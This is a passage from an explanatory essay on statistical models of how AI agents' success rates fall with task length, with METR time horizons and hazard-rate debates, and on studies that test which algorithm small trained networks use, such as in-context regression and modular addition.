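### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple theory. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far, and Ord suggested that for each agent it might be constant. He had in mind a long task as a chain of small steps, where failing at any step ruins the whole and each minute of human work adds the same risk. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Success would decay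 as radioactive atoms do:

success rate = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon, *h*, is the agent's half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The log-logistic curve has two free parameters, but this exponential curve has only *h*, which determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times *h*, and the 99% horizon must be about one seventieth of *h*.

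For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's 15. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. He also drew both curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about equally well, though he asked for a formal comparison. He treated his curve as the null hypothesis because it was simpler. Unlike most null hypotheses, it gave exact numbers and was thought to be roughly true. A departure from it would also be informative, because a falling hazard might mean that agents recover from mistakes, and a rising one that mistakes build up.

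Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, departed much further from the constant-hazard prediction. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR's estimate, on the older of its two task suites, was 27 minutes.

However, one model is weak evidence. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) said that its estimates are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. It put the uncertainty higher for Opus 4.5, whose true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The 95% interval for that model went as low as 109 minutes, and a constant hazard would then imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the older suite's data with a different procedure and got a 50% horizon of only 132 minutes and an 80% horizon about a quarter as long.

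The pattern across models is stronger evidence against a constant hazard. In the paper's current version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times. Part of that difference came from a penalty in METR's fitting procedure that made every curve too shallow, which shortened the 80% horizons. METR corrected this mistake in March 2026. Zhao's fits don't have this fault, and for every leading model they put the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon between 0.10 and 0.29, below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts.

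### Task length as a difficulty score

Jacob Hilton proposed that longer tasks are harder for another reason, which is that they are more likely to contain one especially hard step. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, described this as a contest. The task draws some random numbers, more of them if it is long, and the model draws some too, more of them if it is capable. The model succeeds if it has the highest number. Every number has the same chance of being the highest, so a model with six draws beats a task with three in six contests out of nine. (A Bradley–Terry score is a rating with the same property, that the ratio of two competitors' scores gives the odds of winning.)

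If the number of draws for a task is proportional to its length, the success rate is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), which is METR's curve with *β* fixed at 1. Hilton's account, like Ord's, therefore determines the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon. In Hilton's account, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
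| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 19 min | 93 min |
| Hardest step | 0.25 | 15 min | 72 min |
| METR's estimate | – | 15 min | 27 min |

Hilton checked the prediction against METR's fits for 14 models, which gave values of *β* between 0.71 and 1.13, most of them a little below 1. He attributed the values below 1 to noise in the human times, which would flatten the curve. This is an auxiliary assumption, but a plausible one. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

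Ord replied that it would be more natural to model an agent as facing the steps one after another, with varying chances of success, than to compare only the highest numbers. He repeated that his own curve was a null hypothesis for others to beat, and that he expected them to. Hilton agreed that neither account was complete. Hilton's doesn't allow an agent to fail at an easy step, and Ord's doesn't allow it to recover from a small error.

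On Hilton's curve, the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and at the 50% horizon it is half its starting value. No agent in the contest becomes more reliable as it works, so the hazard can fall this way without any change in the agent during the task.

### A hazard that falls

Hamilton (2026) thought it unlikely that the hazard was constant. Gus Hamilton compared agents with whales, which have about a thousand times as many cells as people but don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because they are better at suppressing errors. He fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

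success rate = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The scale *λ* sets how long an agent typically lasts, and the shape *k* sets how the hazard changes. Ord's curve is the special case where *k* is 1 and the hazard is constant. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. With a *k* of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model he tested. They were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that agents and people who survive the early part of a task are less likely to fail later, and that this drop is larger for people, perhaps because they are better at correcting errors. More capable models had a lower hazard overall but not a lower *k*. He warned that the data were limited and that length and difficulty are very hard to separate in METR's tasks.

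Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the Weibull curve includes his as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

Ord remained puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was so short compared with its 50% horizon that he had been quite sure its *k* would be close to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate was much the same as for other models. Ord suggested that there might be too little data on any one model.

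Rejecting a constant hazard still leaves a choice between the Weibull and log-logistic curves. Hamilton compared them using BIC, which weighs fit against the number of free parameters, and each curve scored better for seven models. METR used cross-validation to compare about a dozen ways of fitting the data. A log-logistic curve with the same *β* for every model did best, and the Weibull curve came close.

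### Where the curves part

In the invented example below, all three curves have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes. The Weibull curve has a *k* of 0.6, and the log-logistic curve is equally steep at its midpoint.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87 seconds | 5 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 50% | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
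| 20% | 3.9 hours | 6.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 1% | 11 hours | 39 hours | 418 hours |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are similar between success rates of 80% and 20%, where METR's data are most informative, but differ widely outside that range. In this example, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a fifth of the log-logistic's. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord estimates the ratio at one twentieth. Two curves that fit equally well therefore give very different estimates of how long a task can be if an agent must get it right 99 times in 100. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because its mechanism seems more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

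Very short and very long tasks are the most useful for telling the two curves apart, and more tasks of middling length would help little. On one-minute tasks in the example, the Weibull curve predicts that the agent fails 4.3% of the time and the log-logistic predicts 2.1%. By the measure used earlier for choosing items, a tester would need about 500 to 700 independent tasks of that length to make the data 99 times as probable under the true curve as under its rival. METR's newer suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. Hamilton thinks it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks at the failure rates that matter for critical systems, which are around one in 10,000.

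Failures on short tasks can also distort a model's estimated time horizon. The log-logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

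All three curves also fall smoothly with task length, but the data may not. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with length, without assuming the shape of the curve in advance. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Allowing for this improved predictions on all 12 of their accuracy measures, mainly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The more likely explanation for the flat stretch is that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI systems as its 2-minute ones. Reading it literally as a hazard would mean that agents hardly ever fail between the second minute and the thirtieth and then start failing again.

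Forecasts of future horizons have a similar problem. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth paths for ability to METR's newer data, and all four fitted about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon reaches one month around September 2028 and 125 years around July 2032. With one simple kind of accelerating growth, the dates are November 2027 and December 2029. On a path that levels off, the horizon almost never reaches one month. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and he thought these would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth. Moss refitted the paths with the older data, and the differences in fit remained small.

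Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. He estimated that one agent, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, would succeed 80% of the time on a typical 110-minute task, but that if the tester drew tasks at random, it would reach 80% only on five-minute tasks, because the hard ones lower the average. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR fits its curve to hard and easy tasks together, so its figure already reflects much of this variation. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to describe METR's figure as one for typical tasks. Barry had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, possibly because he separated tasks with measured human times from those with estimated ones.

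The size of the correction is therefore in doubt, but nobody in the exchange disputed that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. These differences also matter for Hamilton's result, because they can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

### Why one success curve cannot decide

Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The hazard is constant within every task, but the half-life is 400 minutes on easy tasks and 25 minutes on hard ones. The last column shows the success rates we would expect from a single constant hazard, based on the success rate at 25 minutes.

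| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 min | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 50 min | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 100 min | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 200 min | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |
| 400 min | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0.6% |

Success across all tasks falls more and more slowly because the remaining successes are increasingly on easy tasks, where the agent's hazard was low from the start. At 25 minutes, many of its successes are on hard tasks, but at 200 minutes nearly all of them are on easy ones. The decline would also slow if the agent became more reliable the longer it worked, but here the agent doesn't change.

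Ord had raised this possibility himself in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, he wrote, the hazard could be constant within every task even though it appears to vary in the average curve. He made the same point about METR's human results, which combine people of different ability. He didn't discuss this possibility again when he gave up the constant hazard in 2026.

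Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, worked out the extent of the problem in an unreviewed preprint dated November 2026. Zhao is the sole author and reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, code and writing. There seems to be no published reply yet. Some of the argument relies on older results about human mortality, where a population can appear to age more slowly because its frailest members die first.

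One case is easy to check by hand. Suppose each task has a constant hazard *r*, and that *r* varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*, so that most tasks have a low hazard and a few have a high one. The average success rate at length *t* is

∫ *e*^(−*rt*) *h* *e*^(−*hr*) d*r* = *h*/(*h* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/*h*),

where the integral runs over all positive *r*. This is exactly Hilton's curve. METR could collect unlimited data on how success varies with length and still not tell Hilton's contest from a set of tasks that each follow Ord's rule.

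Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce a log-logistic curve with any *β* up to 1 or a Weibull curve with any *k* up to 1. The hazard within each task could even be rising. If every task has its own difficulty and the hazard within tasks follows a Weibull shape, the *k* fitted across tasks is only a minimum for the *k* within them. With a fitted *k* of 0.6, the *k* within tasks could be 0.6, 1 or 3. In a simulation where the hazard within every task was constant, Zhao's fitted curve had a *k* of 0.53, low enough to suggest a steeply falling hazard.

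Hamilton's estimates count against one version of Ord's theory, in which an agent has the same constant hazard on every task, but not against a version in which the constant hazard differs from task to task. The success curve does not determine the shape of the hazard within each task.

### What repeated runs add

METR ran most tasks several times with the same agent, and the curve uses only the average of those runs. How often the runs agree carries extra information. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds on 45% of the 100-minute tasks. Three explanations of that curve make different predictions about how often two runs of the same task will both succeed:

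- If all 100-minute tasks are equally hard and the hazard falls within each, the runs are like two independent draws, and both succeed 20% of the time.
- If the tasks are the mixture in the table, both succeed 36% of the time.
- If the agent can always do some tasks and never do the others, both succeed 45% of the time.

The success rate for a single run of a 200-minute task is also 36%. This is because, with a constant hazard, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed at a task twice in two runs as to succeed once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. That holds for every task in the mixture, whatever its hazard, so it also holds for the average.

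Zhao generalises this to hazards that rise or fall during a task. If the hazard has a Weibull shape *k*, the chance that two runs of a task of length *t* both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. For a 100-minute task, that equivalent length is 200 minutes if the hazard is constant, 141 minutes if it rises with a *k* of 2, and 400 minutes if it falls with a *k* of 0.5. Zhao estimates 1/*k*, which is the number of doublings between the two lengths. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, a lower value means it rises, and a higher value means it falls.

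This depends on several assumptions:

- For any given task, each run succeeds or fails independently of the others.
- Short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty.
- Success across tasks follows the log-logistic curve.
- METR's choice of which tasks to run more often didn't distort the comparison.
- A task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Without this last assumption, *k* doesn't describe what happens during a task at all.

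Zhao says that METR's data don't verify any of them. The first is especially worrying because runs launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server, and so give the same result more often than they should, which would make the hazard appear to rise. To reduce this risk, Zhao also repeated the analysis with only pairs of runs from different batches, started at least an hour apart.

METR has released one set of results from its older suite and one from its newer suite. The table shows how many leading models had a 95% interval for 1/*k* entirely below 1, which is evidence against a constant or falling hazard. Zhao counts a model as leading if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes.

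| Runs used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For the five models in the older release, the estimates from different batches imply that two runs of a task at the agent's 50% horizon would both succeed about 43% to 46% of the time, compared with roughly a third under a constant hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses gave an interval entirely above 1 for any model, so they did not detect a hazard that falls within tasks. Zhao does not treat this as evidence that there is no fall.

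The result looks fragile because, as the last row of the table shows, leaving out the tasks whose lengths METR's researchers had only estimated removes every significant result in the newer release. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models in that release, the median of 1/*k* was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only. Since the combined figure is lower than both separate ones, mixing the two kinds of task may create part of the apparent rise, though the three medians don't all cover the same models, and Zhao hasn't identified the cause.

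Other checks also give reasons for caution. Counting how often three runs all succeed gives another estimate of *k*, which should agree with the first if the assumptions hold. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one. Zhao also replaced the log-logistic curve with a more flexible one, to allow for the kind of irregularity that Nguyen and Fithian found, but the intervals became too wide to be informative. Noise in the human times might work in the other direction, since in its simplest form it would make a rising hazard harder to detect.

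Even if the estimates are right, a *k* above 1 may have little to do with what happens during a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome for 83% of the pairs of task and AI system. This figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the task's length and the system. Runs will agree this often if an agent can either do a task reliably or not do it at all, and Zhao's method will then estimate a steeply rising hazard. The difficulty of METR's tasks may also grow faster than the time people need for them. Zhao accepts that this explanation fits METR's data as well as one in which errors compound.

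Hilton's account can't yet be included in this comparison, because he didn't say what happens when a model tries the same task again. If the task's numbers stay fixed and the model's are redrawn, two runs at the 50% horizon both succeed exactly a third of the time, as they do under the mixture of constant hazards that gives the same curve. If both sets of numbers stay fixed, the two runs always have the same outcome, so both succeed half the time. The estimates of 43% to 46% fall between these two values.

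### Running the same task at several lengths

METR's data contain no task at more than one length, which is why they can't separate a change during the task from a difference between tasks. Zhao therefore calls for an experiment in which agents attempt the same task cut off at several points, with repeated runs at each. For example, a tester could divide a four-hour software project into stages that take a person one, two and four hours, and check the agent's work at the end of each. If the agent completes the first hour's work in 80% of runs, the three kinds of hazard predict the following:

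| Hazard within the task | First hour | First two hours | All four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = 0.6) | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| Constant | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| Rising (*k* = 2) | 80% | 41% | 3% |

The tester has to make this comparison separately for each task, because averaging over easy and hard tasks would bring back the original problem. Even a tester who knew the one-hour rate exactly would need about 60 four-hour runs of one task to make the data 99 times as probable under a falling hazard as under a constant one. A rising hazard of this size would take far fewer runs to detect.

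The stages would also have to be equally hard per hour of human work. If the last two hours contained the hardest step, as in Hilton's account, success would drop there even if the agent had not become less reliable. A tester could partly check this by starting some runs at the later stages, with the earlier work already done correctly. If an agent does well on the last two hours in those runs but badly after doing the first two hours itself, its earlier mistakes are probably the cause. Zhao also suggests inserting errors to see whether agents notice and repair them or go on to make more.

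Scoring is also harder because agents can recover from mistakes. An agent may have a bug in its program after one hour and fix it in the next, so a check at one hour would count a run that later succeeds as a failure. All the survival curves in this dispute treat failure as final. The tester would need to decide in advance whether "failed" means that the work is wrong at the time of the check or that the agent can no longer complete the task, and record both if possible.

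## Which algorithm a trained network uses

Researchers can run a cleaner test than METR's agents allow by training a small network themselves. They then know everything in its training data, can retrain it with one thing changed, and can often write each hypothesis as a formula that predicts every output.

Several groups have done this to study in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The capability claim is that a network learns the new task from the examples. The rival hypothesis is that it uses the examples only to identify the most similar task from its training.

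### Two predictors for linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on a problem simple enough that both hypotheses can be written as formulas. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The prompt contains up to 16 examples. In each one, the input *x* is a list of eight random numbers, and the output *y* is the sum of those numbers weighted by *w*, plus noise. The network has to predict *y* for the next *x*. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks, trained the network only on fresh examples of those tasks, and tested it on tasks outside the set.

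A network that looks up its training tasks can do no better than the stored-task predictor, which works like this:

1. For each training task, add up the squared errors it would make on the examples in the prompt. Call the total *E*.
2. Give the task a weight proportional to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise.
3. Average the training tasks with these weights and use the result as *w*.

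A network that learns from the examples can do no better than ridge regression, which estimates *w* as

(*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*,

where *X* contains the inputs in the prompt, *y* the outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero, and it makes no use of the training tasks. Neither formula is a caricature. The stored-task predictor has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest possible average error on tasks drawn afresh.

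In an invented example, each task is defined by one number, a slope, and *y* is that slope times *x* plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The network has trained on slopes of 0.5 and 2.

| Examples in the prompt | Stored-task prediction for *x* = 3 | Ridge prediction for *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New task, slope 1.2: (1, 1.2) and (2, 2.4) | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Training task, slope 0.5: (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.4 |

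The hypotheses make nearly the same predictions unless the prompt comes from a task outside the training set. Their slope estimates also change differently as examples are added. Adding a third example, (3, 3.6), to the first prompt moves the ridge estimate from 1.14 to 1.18, closer to the true 1.2. The stored-task estimate moves from 0.77 to 0.52, further from the truth, because 0.5 fits the examples a little better than 2 does and the third example increases that advantage.

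Raventós and colleagues measured how close a network is to each predictor by averaging the squared difference between the network's predictions and the predictor's over many prompts, then dividing by the number of dimensions. This measure compares the network's predictions with those of each hypothesis rather than with the right answers, so the network's mistakes are as informative as its successes.

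### How the winner changes with the number of tasks

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely tracked that of the stored-task predictor. The network did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved from the stored-task predictor towards ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more examples of the same tasks. When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, this favoured lookup, as one might expect when a network gets more chances to memorise each task. Above the threshold, further training made the network more like ridge regression, even though the stored-task predictor would have had a lower error on the training data.

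The most informative test items were tasks that lie between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the network matched the stored-task predictor along the whole path from one task to the other. With 1,024, it did better than that predictor at the midpoint but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression there too.

A defender of lookup could reply that a network storing thousands of tasks will store them imprecisely, and that this imprecision helps with new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this version of the hypothesis by replacing each stored task with a spread of similar tasks, using the amount of spread that gave the lowest error on new ones. The network still did better. This test is fairer than one that refutes only exact lookup, because the amount of spread was chosen to favour the lookup hypothesis.

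With enough training tasks, ridge regression and the stored-task predictor give similar answers, so a network close to one will be close to the other. Using more dimensions helps separate them. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression at 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, while the stored-task predictor got further from it as the dimensions increased.

### A blend of the two predictors

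Between the extremes, a network's predictions match neither formula. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a weighted average of the two. The paper studies three settings, which are linear regression, guessing the next ball drawn from an urn, and labelling items. In each, the average combines a predictor based on stored training tasks with a general predictor that doesn't use them. For regression, the general predictor is ridge regression.

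Their formula for the weights resembles the odds calculation described earlier, with a prior that favours simplicity. The log odds of the stored-task predictor over the general one are

*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K*ₛ^*β* − *K*₉^*β*).

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is the general predictor's average loss on the training data minus the stored-task predictor's. *K*ₛ and *K*₉ are the complexities of the stored-task and general predictors. To estimate each one, the researchers compressed the predictor's code, along with any stored tasks it needs, using four compression programs and took the size of the smallest file. The other three letters are free parameters. The stored-task predictor's share of the blend is 1/(1 + *e*^−*η*).

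Suppose that *α* is 0.5, that the complexity term is 6, and that the loss term reaches 3 after 10,000 steps. The loss term then grows with the square root of the number of steps:

| Training steps | Loss term | Log odds | Share of the stored-task predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | −3 | 5% |
| 40,000 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 9 | 3 | 95% |

Early in training, the network mostly uses the simpler general predictor. As training continues, it shifts toward the stored-task predictor because that predictor fits the training data better. This matches earlier observations by several groups that networks can learn to handle new tasks and later lose that ability. With more training tasks, the stored-task predictor needs a larger file, and the network switches to it later.

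Wurgaft and colleagues set the three parameters using 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for checking. They did this for 72 sets of 11 training runs each, without using the networks' weights. On average the blend explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions, agreed with 92% of their labels, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their predictions about urns, which is impressive for three parameters. However, the comparison used prompts from the training tasks, where the two predictors often agree, and the researchers leave new tasks to future work. They also left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network.

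The formula failed in three conditions, all of which involved labelling items with 16 dimensions. When trained on few tasks, the networks in these conditions behaved almost exactly like the stored-task predictor, although it fitted the data hardly better than the general predictor. The formula could explain this only if the stored-task predictor were much simpler, but the two compressed files were about the same size. To correct for this, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the general predictor's code by five in these conditions only. The formula then fitted well, though it still gave the stored-task predictor too little weight in places.

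The correction may reflect a real difficulty, since the general predictor has to find a matching item in the prompt and copy its label, which may be harder for a transformer to learn than a few lines of Python suggest. But the researchers chose the factor after seeing the failure, so the three conditions can't count as successes for the formula. They also made no such correction for items with eight dimensions, where the general predictor uses the same copying rule. If that rule is five times as complex for a transformer as its file size implies, the factor should apply there too.

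The results only partly supported another prediction, that a network trained for long enough should match the stored-task predictor completely. With a constant learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training), the networks levelled off before reaching that point. Reducing the rate over time brought some of them closer, but the effect could depend on details as small as whether the rate took 500 or 5,000 steps to build up before it was reduced.

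Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. The two groups measure different things. Suppose a network's distance to ridge regression falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while its distance to the stored-task predictor falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the two predictors are 0.8 apart. The network has come closer to ridge regression, but on the relative scale that Wurgaft and colleagues use, where 0 is ridge regression and 1 is the stored-task predictor, it has moved toward the stored-task predictor, from 0.125 to 0.25. They observed this pattern with 256 and 512 training tasks and expect the networks to switch to the stored-task predictor eventually. These task counts are far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues reported, and the two studies also used different networks and amounts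 of noise, so the result doesn't show what happens with 30,000 tasks.

### Memory or speed

The change from lookup to learning has two rival explanations. One is that a network's memory is limited, so it learns a general rule when there are too many tasks to store. The other is that memorising and learning the rule develop separately, and the network uses whichever develops faster. Memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, so a network trained on many tasks learns the general rule first and then has less to gain from memorising.

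Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, compared these explanations using a one-layer transformer that labels items. If limited memory caused the switch, a network that had learned the general rule should keep it. In their experiments, a network could lose the rule as it memorised the items, but only with heavier penalties on large weights in one part of the network. They conclude that learning speed explains the switch in their network, but that memory could be the limit in others.

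They also found that near the threshold of about 10,000 items, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either memorised or generalised, with few in between. As with the changed word problems, an average can mislead, because it would look like a blend of memorising and generalising even though hardly any single network does both.

### Four predictors instead of two

Two predictors are enough only if the network does nothing else important. Gibson, Cui and Reddy used four in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026). Their networks read Markov chains, which are sequences where the chance of each symbol depends only on the one before. A network can memorise the chains from training or estimate the pattern from the prompt. Either way, it can count how often single symbols occur or how often one symbol follows another.

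In an invented example, the prompt is A B A B A B A. The network has trained on one chain that changes symbol 90% of the time and another that repeats the symbol 90% of the time. The four predictors give these chances that the next symbol is B:

| | Counts single symbols | Counts pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the prompt | 43% | 100% |
| Looks up a training chain | 50% | 90% |

Both training chains produce A and B equally often, so a predictor that counts single symbols can't distinguish them and averages the two. Counting pairs of symbols identifies the chain at once.

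Gibson and colleagues tested which predictor a network matched by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and each predictor's, giving equal weight to training chains and new ones. Early in training, almost every network was closest to estimating from single symbols. With few training chains, networks then moved to looking up chains by single symbols, and gradually to looking them up by pairs. With many chains, they switched abruptly to estimating from pairs. With intermediate numbers of chains, they estimated from pairs for a while and later changed to lookup.

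The two pair-counting predictors are the best possible for the training chains and for new chains, so a researcher who wanted only two would probably choose those. Comparing networks with only these two would have hidden both stages in which the network counts single symbols. An early network would have scored somewhere between "memorises" and "generalises" on a relative scale, when it was already generalising by a cruder method. The abrupt change would also have been hard to interpret, because the network switches from one kind of counting to another but generalises both before and after.

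Comparing a network with the four predictors doesn't always show which algorithm it uses. With many training chains, both single-symbol predictors assign nearly equal probabilities to all symbols, so a network can seem to match both. Measurements inside the network helped distinguish some of the algorithms. When networks began to use pairs, their first layer started to take information mainly from the previous symbol. The second layer then picked out symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one in networks that estimated from pairs, but gathered information from the whole sequence in networks that looked up chains by pairs.

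Gibson and colleagues also suggest that speed explains the first of two thresholds and memory the second. Above the first, a network learns to estimate from pairs before it can memorise the chains. Above the second, they think, it can't store the chains reliably and so never goes back to lookup. The second threshold is less certain, because it rests partly on extrapolating how long networks take to switch. If something similar holds for regression, Wurgaft and colleagues' view that networks eventually return to lookup could be correct below the second threshold, and Raventós and colleagues' view could be correct above it.

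### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also give the same correct answers by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, which means starting again from zero after 58, as a clock does after 12. In the networks they studied most closely, the internal representations of the numbers formed circles, like the hours on a clock face. A circle allows at least two ways of adding:

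- The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as when somebody works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Other researchers had already found it in such networks.
- The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answer depends on which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in.

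A network gives every possible answer *c* a score and chooses the highest. For numbers *a* and *b* on a circle with an angle *θ* for each step of one, the two algorithms predict these scores:

- clock: cos(*θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*θ*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both are highest at the right answer, but the pizza's scores shrink as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, for sums that come to 4, the score of the right answer would be:

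| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and doesn't indicate a slice. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%; with three circles, it was 91.4%.

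Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held constant. In a transformer, attention controls how much information each position takes from the others, and the clock algorithm relies on it to multiply the two inputs. They used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart.

Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to a small change in each number's representation. The responses are identical if the network averages the two numbers first, as the pizza algorithm does, but generally differ if it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the right answers' scores among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low if the scores depend on how far apart the numbers are.

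| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Standard network | Fixed-attention network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Well below 100% | Near 100% | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network and compared its scores for every combination of *a*, *b* and *c* with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock algorithm might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit for a messy network and been wrong about how the network adds.

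The evidence that the standard network uses the clock algorithm is less clear. After the researchers isolated the network's circles, the scores depended on the sum of the two numbers, which the clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the last step of the algorithm is imperfect, but don't test this.

The two algorithms also describe only some of the networks. When the researchers varied the strength of attention, some networks seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Of the networks that learned to add perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer had circular representations, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used methods nobody had yet worked out.

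### When several explanations pass the same test

Internal measurements can separate the clock from the pizza. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a careful enough look inside a network always reveals a single algorithm. They used networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

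Researchers look for the algorithm inside a network in two main ways. They can find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then interpret what its neurons compute. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To check a match, they replace those neurons' activity with their activity on a different input and see whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm.

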